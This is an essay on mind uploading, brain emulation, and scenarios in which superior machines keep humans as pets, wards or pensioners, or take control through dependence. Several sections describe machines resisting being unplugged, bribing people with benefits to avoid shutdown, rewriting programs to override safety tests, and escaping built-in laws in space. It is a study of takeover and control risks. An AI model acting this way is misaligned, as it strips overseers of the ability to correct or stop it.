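At one clump a second, day and night, the operation would take nearly thirteen years, because the 40 billion neurons that Moravec assumed elsewhere in the essay make up 400 million clumps. In his 1991 version, the surgeon removes the brain layer by layer, using a hand that is packed with microscopic machinery and sinks deeper with each layer. When the surgeon lifts its hand, the empty body dies and the patient wakes up in a new one.

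Although the button is a good test of the program, it does little to show whether the patient survives. If the simulation sends the right signals, the rest of the brain will behave as it did before, and the patient will say that nothing has changed, whether or not the simulation feels anything.

### Life as a program

Since the simulations no longer have to keep pace with living neurons, the patient can speed them up. Moravec suggested a thousand times the normal rate in the 1970s and ten thousand times in 1991. At the higher rate, a friend's five-second remark would seem to last about fourteen hours. Moravec expected the patient to get so impatient that he would alter his own program to delay boredom.

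The other powers in the 1976–78 essay follow from the fact that a computer can read out a program without damaging it. People could inspect and improve their own minds. They could make a thousand copies of themselves, or store one on magnetic tape in case of an accident, so that if they died they would lose only the memories formed since the last copy. They could travel to the moon by radio. Moravec also expected people to eventually be able to merge two sets of memories, each labelled with where the events took place. These might come from two copies of one person or from different people, and he hoped to include dolphins, whales and perhaps giant squid.

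### Is the copy the same person?

The idea of moving a mind into a machine assumes that, in Moravec's words, "the essence of you is an information packet". On this view, which he called *pattern identity* in *Mind Children*, a person is a pattern of mental activity, and the brain matters only because it carries the pattern. The rival view is that a person is a particular living body, or at least a particular brain.

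The slow operation makes pattern identity look more obvious than it is. Because the patient never loses his train of thought, it is hard to name a moment when he dies. But the trip to the moon has no such continuity, since one computer reads out the program and another starts running it. If pattern identity is true, the patient doesn't need to stay awake or keep his old brain working during the operation. Robin Hanson drew this conclusion in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he imagined taking a brain apart, recording the state of each small unit and its connections, and running the resulting model. He expected some people to volunteer even if the process destroyed their brains.

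In Moravec's scenario, a traveller whose mind runs as a program goes to the Moon. Normally the version of her on Earth would be shut down during the trip, and her program would return to the old machine with its lunar memories. Moravec also considered the hardest case for his theory, in which the original is left running, and concluded that there would then be two separate versions of her.

Both have her pattern at the moment of departure, so pattern identity implies that both are the traveller. But they are not identical to each other, since after a week they have different memories, and hurting one doesn't hurt the other. Two things that are identical to a third must be identical to each other, so the theory needs some repair.

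One solution is to say that the traveller survives only if there is a single copy. But then whether she is alive on the moon depends on whether a technician on Earth has turned off a machine, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that somebody continues her memories and character, even if that person isn't identical to her. On his view, having two such people is no worse than having one.

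Suppose, however, that the technician returns after a week to shut down the version on Earth for good. If only the pattern matters, all she loses is a week of memories. She might still object strongly, and telling her that somebody on the moon remembers her childhood probably wouldn't help. Moravec could offer to merge the two sets of memories first so that nothing would be lost, but it is still unclear whether she would wake up afterwards. Pattern identity explains how somebody like her could carry on her life, but it doesn't show that she has nothing to fear.

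Hanson expected some people to regard the end of a short-lived copy as death, and others to think it not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. The second group would more readily accept risky jobs for their copies, so he expected them to become more numerous. Belief in pattern identity could therefore spread among uploads whether or not it is true.

Some philosophers reject the theory behind mind transfer. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, a 2026 paper defending an idealist view, treats consciousness as a basic feature of reality that is tied to living bodies, so a computer could run only an unconscious copy of a mind. This would rule out mind transfer, but anyone who isn't already an idealist has little reason to accept the premise.

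### Could a program replace neurons?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose disputed the assumption that a program can do everything neurons do. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) begins with Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so their understanding can't consist in following such rules. He suggested that the brain uses undiscovered physics, connected with quantum gravity, that no computer could reproduce.

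The usual reply is that mathematicians can see the statement is true only if they know the rules are consistent. This would be hard to know for rules as complicated as a whole brain's, and mathematicians make mistakes, so their own reasoning may be inconsistent. Hanson called Penrose's suggestion about the physics extremely unlikely. He argued that brain states survive small disturbances and that ordinary physics and chemistry act locally, so there should be an adequate model of each small unit, though it might be hard to find.

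The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, however well the program imitates somebody who understands. If he is right, the surgeon's simulations could give perfect outputs even though the mind was missing, and pressing the button would not reveal its absence. Penrose's view, by contrast, implies that the simulations would eventually give wrong outputs, so the operation could in principle test his view.

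Vinge described both men's arguments as widely respected, but reported that participants in a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a computer company, generally agreed that minds could exist outside biology. He pointed out that this was to be expected at a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". A minority raised a more practical worry, that single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every year, engineers would make up the difference in 33 years.

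### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call the technical part of the project brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't.

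By this standard, nobody is close to emulating a person. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring maps, down to individual synapses, only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish.

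The method also differs greatly from Moravec's operation. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that neuroscientists can't yet work out from such images how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. Two synapses that look alike may behave differently. Moravec's surgeon obtains this information in the first step of the operation. Kording and colleagues propose training a program on tissue that researchers have both tested and imaged, but the necessary data don't exist. They suggest trying the retina first and say that if the method can't work even there, the programme fails.

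Flies have attracted the most publicity. A wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware, inspired videos in 2026 of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) examined the projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the projects whose code he could find had no working loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber program had been trained so much on one piece of music that it hardly used its visual input and couldn't play others.

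A more serious fly model, published by Philip Shiu and others in 2024, gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. It still predicted some of the circuits for feeding and grooming, so wiring alone explains a good deal about how a fly's brain works. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the published code is based on Shiu's work and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which seems very optimistic because the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is only 0.2% of the whole.

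### Keeping up by becoming something else

Even a mind transferred perfectly to new hardware would still have the design of a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. It would have to compete with programs that engineers had designed for specific jobs. Speeding it up wouldn't help for long, since those programs could run on the same computers.

Moravec thought people would have to change because no one could carry all the world's knowledge. They would choose which memories and skills to hold at any time. Other people's skills would often be better than their own, and the temptation to swap would be overwhelming. He expected "a gradual erosion of individuality" and eventually a single community mind. In the 1991 version, Moravec comments "That's life" when the patient's friends soon complain that he has become more like the machines than like his former self.

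This weakens the case for transfer as an escape. If a violinist exchanges her playing for somebody else's, then her sense of humour, then most of her memories, the resulting mind keeps up with the machines, but it is doubtful that it is still hers. Moravec's own theory of pattern identity makes the problem worse, because it implies that a person does not survive the loss of their pattern. He could reply that people already change a great deal between the ages of five and fifty, but they don't grow up by replacing their character with whatever is most marketable.

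Vinge thought immortality would force such changes even without competition. A mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually have little fellow feeling for the person it once was.

### A labour market of copies

Hanson asked how uploads would affect wages. His scenario assumes that artificial intelligence proves harder to achieve than brain modelling. Engineers would then copy minds without understanding them, much as programmers can move software to a new computer without knowing how it works. Human skills would still be valuable, and each skilled worker could be copied.

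Hanson's example is a contract lawyer deciding whether to make a copy of herself. She makes one if she thinks its life will be worth living. The copy needs no upbringing or training, and it can borrow to buy its computer and repay the loan from its wages. Suppose hardware, power and repayments cost $6,000 a year, and the lawyer would be content with another $2,000 to live on. She will keep making copies until competition has pushed the wage down to $8,000. A human lawyer who needs $30,000 a year for rent and food can't compete at that wage.

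It makes little difference if most uploads refuse to copy themselves, because a few willing ones are enough. Hanson thought a large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of one person. Lenders would look for capable people who valued life even when it was hard, so such people would soon dominate the population. He expected uploads to keep whatever made them better workers in the long run and give up other comforts. They would not become as poor as possible, because extreme poverty would make them less productive.

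In Hanson's scenario, total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares in the new economy could get richer even as their wages fell. He advised readers to spread their investments and governments to tax uploads rather than ban them, though he admitted that, if each copy were counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He argued that delay would favour the few, because computers would get cheaper in the meantime and the first few dozen uploads could fill almost every job before anyone else arrived.

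But he gave uploads themselves a new reason to fear subordination, since someone who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working. Ownership might be a problem even without theft, because a person who enters a computer that somebody else owns depends on the owner to keep existing. Hanson (2000) later argued that most of the first uploads would be corporate projects, since companies could run them at a profit well before most individuals could afford a non-destructive transfer. Moravec does not discuss who would pay for the machine in his essay.

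Hanson's starting assumption that uploads would arrive before human-level AI is also less plausible now, because AI programs already do much mental work while researchers are still struggling to emulate a fly's brain. If human-level AI arrives first, employers will have much less reason to pay for uploads, and an uploaded lawyer will compete with programs as well as with her own copies. Hanson accepted that affordable human-level AI would end the upload era, but it may prevent that era from starting.

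### Amplified and merged humans

Vinge proposed a less drastic option, *intelligence amplification*, in which people would keep their brains and use computers to extend them. He thought this was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. By his estimate, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he expected the internet to develop into a tool that combined humans and machines.

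He also discussed direct links to the brain. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but engineers would need to place a vast web of electrodes with great precision. For faster links, he suggested implanting the connection in an animal embryo so that the brain could grow around it.

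Vinge hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, but admitted that he couldn't show it was. Enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of deadly competition shaped human nature, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Chess also suggests that the advantage of amplification may be temporary. Teams of people and computers did well for some years after Kasparov's defeat, but the human partners had less and less to add as the programs improved.

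Kurzweil combined amplification with transfer. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that implants would improve perception, memory and reasoning by 2029, and that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. Such a merger avoids the traveller's problem as long as only one of each person exists. But if an implant began with as much computing power as the brain and doubled in power every two years, the brain would supply less than 0.1% of the total after twenty years. The merged person might still feel in charge, but nearly all the thinking would happen in the machine, and whoever designed or updated the implant would have great influence over the result.

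Kurzweil expected that people who declined the implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with those who had them. Vinge thought the people who declined could ask for kind treatment at most, perhaps with the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves".

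## Humans kept as pets, wards or pensioners

People who refused implants and mind transfer would have to live beside the machines, and their welfare would depend on how the machines treated them. Several writers of the period expected the machines to look after people, and compared this to keeping a pet, running a nature reserve or paying a pension, though these comparisons imply very different lives for people.

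### Three tests of custody

One can judge the extent of such custody by asking who makes the final decisions, whether those in care can leave, and whether the carer can withdraw care.

| In care | Who has the final decision? | Can they leave? | Can the care end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | The owner, within animal-welfare law | Rarely, and strays usually live worse | Yes, the owner can give it up or have it put down |
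| Zoo animal | The zoo | No | Yes, if the zoo closes or has too many of its kind |
| Animals in a nature reserve | The animals from day to day, but a government decides whether the reserve exists | Often, though the land outside may be dangerous | Yes, if the government wants the land |
| Child | The parents, under the eye of the courts | Not until it grows up | Parents may fail, but the law obliges them or the state to provide |
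| Pensioner | The pensioner | Yes | Only if the fund fails or the law changes, and pensioners can vote |

A healthy pensioner is hardly in custody. She lives on other people's work, but she decides how to spend her day and can vote against a government that cuts her pension. A child and a pet dog are both in custody, but the child's parents are supposed to prepare it to manage without them, and nobody does that for a dog.

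A carer may also protect a population without protecting every member of it. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius because its breeding programme already had enough animals with similar genes. Machines that wanted to preserve humanity might be just as willing to sacrifice particular people.

### Pets and dogs

Minsky's remark about pets, if he made it, describes very insecure custody. Darrach introduces it with a computer that runs the economy or the nuclear defences and comes to value its own efficiency above its duty to people. Minsky then comments that people might never get control back from the computers and "would survive at their sufferance". He adds, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." This was the best result he could think of once people had lost control, and it would last only as long as the computers wanted pets. He gives no reason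 why a computer that manages an economy would want any. The magazine also printed the line in large type on the same page, without the sentences that explain it.

Minsky is calmer in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on the social effects of computers. He expects that "intellectually superior beings", whether or not people keep control of them, will utterly change people's activities and aspirations. The essay supports the view that he took superior machines seriously, but not the claim that he talked about pets.

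Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, made an equally famous comparison. In the usual version, he looks forward to a time when people will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and adds that he is rooting for the machines. Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, posted this version to a mailing list within days of Shannon's death, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* repeats it.

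The two halves of the quotation answer different questions in the longer text of Liversidge's (1987) interview with Shannon. Asked whether he found the growing strength of chess computers depressing, Shannon replied that he was rooting for machines and had always been on their side. Asked later whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, he said he could, very easily, and that he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Joining the two answers makes him sound eager for humans to be subordinate to robots. *Omni* printed a slightly different text, so its editors may have joined the sentences. Shannon said he didn't know whether machines would replace people, and Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* reports that he doubted they would take over.

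Even a loving owner decides what a dog eats and whether it has puppies, and American shelters still put down hundreds of thousands of unwanted cats and dogs every year. People have also bred dogs to suit themselves for thousands of years, which is why many pugs struggle to breathe. A machine that was fond of humans might likewise breed them to be smaller, calmer and easier to please.

### Protection that nobody can refuse

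Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) describes machines whose custody of humans never fails. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids, comes across a new shop run by small, graceful machines called humanoids. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They offer his wife a free trial and tell him it is time to discuss closing his business, since his androids can't compete. Their brochure shows a woman toiling at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, and then enjoying herself while a humanoid does the work.

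The last part of the motto causes the trouble, because almost everything people do carries some risk. On the evening of the first meeting, Underhill enjoys mending a screen door with his own hands, but anyone using a hammer may hit his thumb. The humanoids eventually forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* reports that anyone who resists must undergo brain surgery, which removes both the desire to rebel and the memory of having done so.

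Williamson's humanoids make every important decision, and people can't escape by moving because the humanoids have already spread to many planets. Customers can accept a free trial of the service but can never cancel it. Minsky's pets would live in fear of losing their owners' favour, but Williamson's wards are assured of permanent care and would be glad to be rid of it.

The humanoids' brain operations also reveal a gap in the three tests. After surgery, which takes an afternoon, a patient agrees with every decision and has no wish to leave, so he might well report that he is free. A useful fourth question is whether the carer can change what those in its care want, as dog breeders do over generations.

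Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) describes a harsher future, in which machines rule in 2050 and treat human workers much as farmers treat livestock. The machines look after people only for their work, so this isn't really custody. Warwick argued that people dominate other animals because people are more intelligent, and farm, cage or kill them as they please. He thought more intelligent machines would have the same power over people and could be expected to use it in the same way.

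Farmers look after a working animal as long as it earns more than its keep. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars replaced them. Warwick's scenario has the same main weakness, since machines able to rule the world could probably build something cheaper to run than a human labourer. His argument from animals is also weaker than it looks, because people treat different species so differently. They eat cattle, pamper dogs, spend large sums on pandas and ignore most beetles. Greater intelligence would probably let machines decide what happens to humans, but we can't infer from it how they would treat us.

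### Moravec's retirement economy

Moravec's *Robot* (1998) has the most detailed plan for keeping humans in comfort. An early version of the relevant chapter circulated as *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). The plan starts from the problem of how people would pay for food and manufactured goods once robots run the farms and factories. People could still sell one another entertainment and personal services, but the money to buy goods used to come from human farmers and factory workers who bought those services. Robots wouldn't buy them, so money would pile up in the automated industries. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

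Shareholders would still receive dividends, as feudal lords once lived on rents. Moravec thought the majority would not put up with a hereditary class of idle owners and would vote to change the system. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec himself suggested extending social security. Governments would tax the robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age until people retired at birth.

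The pensions could be generous. Giving eight billion people $100,000 a year each would cost $800 trillion, six or seven times what the world produces today. But if output doubled every two years, the same pensions would take less than 1% of it after twenty years.

Moravec saw that people would need some hold over companies far cleverer than themselves, and he proposed several:

- Only humans would vote, so they would set the taxes. He expected few qualms about keeping thinking machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it.
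- Engineers would build corporate law into each company's character. A powerful reasoning system would make the plans, but much simpler modules would determine which outcomes it found desirable, and these would include human rights and limits on monopoly.
- "Police clauses" would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue, by refusing to deal with it or by force.
- Companies that grew too large would have to split into competitors.
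- Companies could not sell people dangerous powers. Anyone who wanted to become a superhuman machine would have to give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to settle in space.

Formally, these people are pensioners rather than pets, since they vote, own property and can leave the planet. But Moravec expected companies to build detailed models of their customers' minds and steer them with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He discusses this as a way to sell products, but taxes would be the companies' biggest expense, so they would have a strong reason to use the same skill on voters. Unless the companies' built-in laws ruled this out completely, voters would choose whatever the companies had persuaded them to choose. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of the book, reports that people would own the companies "only nominally",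 and that Moravec wondered whether humans would end up like animals in a preserve, or like pets.

Competition between governments would also push pensions down. Moravec expected large countries to give way to small "tribes", each taxing the companies in its territory. A company with no human staff can move anywhere, so a tribe that taxed too heavily would lose its income. He thought tribes would learn to keep their taxes modest. Those taxes might have to be very low if neighbouring tribes kept undercutting them.

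### Why the pensions would stop

In 1995 Platt objected that a scheme with one set of rules to catch machines that broke another set seemed fundamentally unstable. Moravec agreed, saying, "It is unstable." He thought writing the companies' laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did and would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century, but he didn't expect even good laws to hold for ever.

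In Moravec's scenario, the failure would begin in space. High taxes and safety rules on Earth would encourage companies to move their research to the asteroids, where energy is plentiful and explosions would not endanger anyone. The research divisions would obey their parent companies for a while, but eventually a parent company would go bankrupt and leave its division without an owner. Far from voters and tax collectors, the division would redesign itself, and its built-in laws would constrain it less with each revision. Moravec called the result "superintelligent wildlife". It would compete with other abandoned divisions and with people who had turned themselves into machines. Those that fell behind would become raw material for the survivors, which would eventually want the Earth.

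Suppose Earth's economy doubles every four years, while the resources of the wild machines, which pay no taxes, double every two. Even if the machines start with a millionth of Earth's resources, they will catch up after about 80 years. Moravec suggested that police clauses might grow into a planetary defence. Voters could also forbid companies to leave working machinery in space after a bankruptcy. But a single escape would be enough to start this growth, and a defence that held for decades might still fail as the machines outside grew.

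Hanson suspected that Moravec was torn between peaceful socialism and savage competition, and had simply put one on Earth and the other in space. Moravec replied in Extropians Digest (1993), an email newsletter for people interested in radical technology. He thought that in the easiest future the robots would take over as soon as they could and "biology is a dead duck". His plan "holds the fort a little longer" in one unusual place through clever engineering. He therefore saw humanity's retirement as a delay that people would have to work for, though his cheerful descriptions of it make this easy to miss.

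### Reasons a machine might have for keeping people

Fredkin doubted that superior machines would have much to do with people. He asked McCorduck to imagine two of them, Sam and George, standing close together so that they could exchange as much information as possible. A visitor knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Sam can only answer "Things in general," because before the visitor has finished the question, Sam has said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said in their lives.

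A much faster machine could still be interested in people. Botanists spend whole careers on plants, which are slow and never reply. Sam could also chat with visitors using only a tiny part of his capacity while the rest of him talked to George. Fredkin's more important point was that such machines would eventually have goals of their own, because it is hard to enslave something a million times smarter than you. Even if conversation didn't interest them, they might have other reasons to look after people.

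*Affection* was Moravec's favourite. He told Platt that customers would want robots that cared only about their owners' interests, and that manufacturers would program them accordingly. That affection might not survive once robots designed other robots for work that involved no human customers. It might also survive in an unwelcome form. Moravec imagined a later robot explaining why you shouldn't do something you want to do, "because it loves you", an explanation Williamson's humanoids could also have given.

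*Built-in rules* don't require the machine to feel anything, but they fail if it finds a loophole or builds a successor without them. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec suggested that even machines in space might divide their minds into a design they changed often and a "constitution" they rarely changed. They might keep much of corporate law in the constitution, partly because a reputation for decency is useful to someone who lives forever. But constitutions would still change occasionally, and the more successful ones would spread. A rule protecting humans would therefore be safe only as long as machines with it did about as well as machines without it.

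Moravec also counted on curiosity. He thought machines would be interested in people for the same reason that people are interested in the origin of life. But curiosity doesn't require living subjects, since historians can study the Romans although none are alive. If machines could easily simulate human society, as Moravec expected, they could satisfy their curiosity without keeping real people. Curiosity also doesn't guarantee kind treatment, since researchers sometimes harm the mice they study.

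*Trade* would give machines a reason to keep people who had something to offer. In the retirement economy, people offer their business as customers, which every company needs to pay its taxes. But the customers' money comes from these taxes. If companies pay $100 in tax and pensioners spend it all on their products, the companies as a group get their $100 back but have given the goods away. Each company needs customers because the others have them, but as a group they would be richer if the arrangement ended.

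Ordinary profit-seeking might lead to human subordination without any machine rebellion. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and finally its chief executive with machines. Each replacement makes financial sense but removes a person whose purposes the business used to serve. If its shareholders and customers were also automated companies, it could keep making batteries with no humans involved.

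Fredkin described another kind of trade, in which a clever machine might "toss us a few tidbits", such as a cure for some disease, to keep people from pulling the plug. People would leave the machine alone in exchange for these benefits, and it could stop providing them as soon as people could no longer interfere.

Indifferent machines might let people live undisturbed for a long time if they wanted nothing that people need. If they did want such things, they could destroy people incidentally, as builders destroy an ants' nest when they put a house on it. Optimists reply that space has plenty of room and that Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so machines could spare it and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that Bernard Arnault, a billionaire with about $170 billion, will not give a stranger $77 merely because it is the same tiny fraction of his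 wealth. He is right that the smallness of a sacrifice is not a motive for making it. But Arnault might give $77 to someone he cared about very slightly, so a machine would not need to care much about people to leave them their sunlight.

### Would property law protect people?

Hanson thought people should rely on law rather than the machines' feelings. In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he compared the question to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible retiree looks for low prices, pleasant company and protection from thieves, and doesn't much mind whether the locals share her values. Hanson therefore wanted robots that were capable and law-abiding, whatever their other values.

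He argues that if millions of machines own things, make contracts and lend one another money, each depends on courts that protect property. Robbing the humans would set a precedent that might frighten every other owner. Humans could therefore live on their investments among far more productive machines, much as retired people today live among younger workers who rarely try to take their savings.

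This is a stronger argument than an appeal to kindness, because it gives even selfish machines a reason to treat humans well. It works best if there are many machines with different interests, and if they develop within human institutions and keep using them. A single machine that controlled everything would not need property law.

Law can protect some owners and exclude others. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while they took land from its native inhabitants, and this didn't make them doubt their own titles to land. Machines could tell humans apart from themselves even more easily. Retired people are also protected because most workers expect to grow old and many have parents they love. Humans would lack this protection under machines, since no machine expects to become human.

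Machines could end up with everything without breaking the law. People would be signing contracts with parties who understood them far better than they understood themselves, and some would sell their shares for whatever the machines had taught them to want. Human courts sometimes appoint guardians for people who can no longer manage money, and a machine court might reasonably conclude that every human needed one. People who had relied on property to keep them out of custody would then become wards.

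Property law would not help people who had no property. In the same 1993 exchange, Hanson advised people to spread their investments. Moravec replied in Extropians Digest that many people weren't equipped to invest well and that even clever ones had bad luck. Someone whose investments had failed and whose labour was nearly worthless would have no way to recover financially. Albus's trusts would at least give everyone shares to start with, but they would also need a rule against selling them.

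Without such measures, the custodians might be human. Naked Capitalism's *Utopian Robotics* (2014) imagines rich robot owners who keep, feed and protect other people as status symbols. The owners program the robots so that these "pets" can't get food or safety from anyone else's machines, and the law would work perfectly on the owners' behalf.

### Zookeepers, gods and mothers

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen possible futures with advanced AI. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In the "protector god" scenario, the AI wants people to be happy, but it intervenes only in ways that let them feel in control of their lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

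Life under the protector god would be far more pleasant than in the zoo, but people would have no more power. The AI would make the final decisions in both scenarios, and nobody could escape it or stop it from changing its mind. People in the zoo would at least know that the AI was in charge. Tegmark points out that the god would also have to allow some preventable suffering to stay hidden. A parent whose child died of a disease that the AI could have cured might not think that preserving everyone's feeling of independence justified the death.

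Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people would not be able to keep superintelligent machines submissive and should try to give them maternal instincts instead. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to give machines such instincts technically.

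Hinton's proposal addresses the problem that ruined Moravec's retirement economy, which is that machines can rewrite themselves. A mother who could take a pill to stop caring about her baby would refuse it, because she wouldn't want the baby to suffer. Hinton expected most caring machines to keep their maternal instincts for the same reason. If he is right, affection might last longer than rules, which a machine may see only as obstacles. But the machine would have to care about humans in the right way from the start, since it would protect a slightly mistaken instinct just as firmly.

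Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN at the same conference that this was the wrong framing, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly chief executive of OpenAI, preferred cooperative relationships between people and machines. Yann LeCun was more sympathetic, but he wanted engineers to build in both empathy and submission to humans, whereas Hinton had proposed maternal care because he thought submission wouldn't work.

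Li's objection is serious because a baby controls very little. Its crying gets it fed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. A baby also grows up, whereas humanity would stay dependent as the machine became ever more capable. Maternal instinct in nature is usually directed at a mother's own offspring, so a machine might well feel it more strongly for machines it had designed than for humans.

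A good mother also lets her child climb trees, whereas Williamson's humanoids would have cut the trees down. Engineers who wanted to build a machine like the mother would have to specify how much danger it should allow, and people disagree about this even when raising their own children. If the machine settled the disagreement, people would still be its wards. To overrule it, they would need some source of power other than its love for them.

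## Loss of control through dependence on machines

Machines could end up making the important decisions even if they felt nothing about people and nobody meant to put them in charge. This is subordination by dependence, in which people hand machines one decision after another until taking those decisions back would be ruinous.

People can depend on machines without being subordinate to them. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The airlines couldn't work without their computers, but people still decided which cities to serve and which software to buy. In the scenario, machines make those decisions too, so switching them off would leave nobody able to run the airline.

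### Mechanical ministers

C. Maxwell Cade, a British science writer, described an international version in *Other Worlds Than Ours* (1966). In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he assumes that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort. A government that had paid for one would want to use it fully, including for major national policy decisions. It would then have to choose how much to tell the machine. Withholding facts would lead to poor advice, but Cade thought that a machine given all the facts would in effect run the country.

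A prime minister can overrule even a minister who knows everything, so knowledge alone would not give a machine control. But a prime minister who understands much less than the machine has little basis for overruling it. Cade also expected that a country led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would soon dominate the rest. Other governments would then have to surrender to "mechanical ministers" or submit to countries that already had, and eventually a single authority would rule the Earth.

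The table presents this choice as a game between two countries, with made-up scores from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). Country A's score comes first.

| | B keeps human rulers | B obeys a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human rulers** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A obeys a machine** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A scores one point more by obeying a machine, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both obey and score 1, when each would have scored 3 if neither had obeyed.

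The score of 4 is doubtful. In Cade's account, the leaders of the winning country have surrendered it to their machine, so they have conquered the world for the machine. If that is worth only 2 to them, each government does best to keep human rulers as long as the other does. Two governments that could check on each other might then both keep human rulers and score 3 each. Cade's dilemma is therefore hardest to escape if leaders don't notice that they are giving up control, or would give up almost anything to beat their rivals.

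### Why not unplug it?

Four years later, Darrach wrote in *Life* that American power grids, telephones, airlines, food distribution and government offices would face breakdown if anyone disconnected their computers, and he called this dependence irreversible. He expected people to rely on computers for judgement too. Planners would gradually let computers control nearly the whole economy. The Defense Department might have to let machines plan strategy and tactics because they were faster and cheaper. Diplomats would defer to computers that predicted Soviet policy by simulating the entire Soviet state, including any computers that held power there.

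Why not unplug a system that got out of hand? In the article, Minsky answers that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defends it is "like cutting off its food supply". He adds that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI and would have America at their mercy. (Darrach's quotations are unreliable, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who said it.)

The military danger from the Russians and the danger to the food supply need different remedies. A treaty under which both countries switched off their computers at the same time would remove the military danger, but people would still go hungry. Trained staff and simple backup machines could keep food moving, but the country would still be weaker than a rival that had left its computers on.

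Minsky also had little faith in safeguards inside the machine. Programmers could make it test every important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that wrote its own programs could write one that overrode the test. Checking the machine from outside was already difficult with the larger computers of 1970. According to Darrach, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted the problem of control solved before anybody put computers in charge of essential systems, because engineers would afterwards have to repair a system that they couldn't stop. Minsky's argument applies even to a machine that doesn't resist being switched off, unlike the scheming machine that Good worried about in the same year.

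### Decisions that Weizenbaum would not delegate

Weizenbaum set out his objections to delegation in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), long before he attacked Moravec. He denied that modern society had needed computers to survive after the war. Governments, banks and armies might have handled their growing workload in other ways, such as decentralising it. Instead, they eagerly built computers into everything they did, and became so dependent on them that removing them would have wrecked the whole structure.

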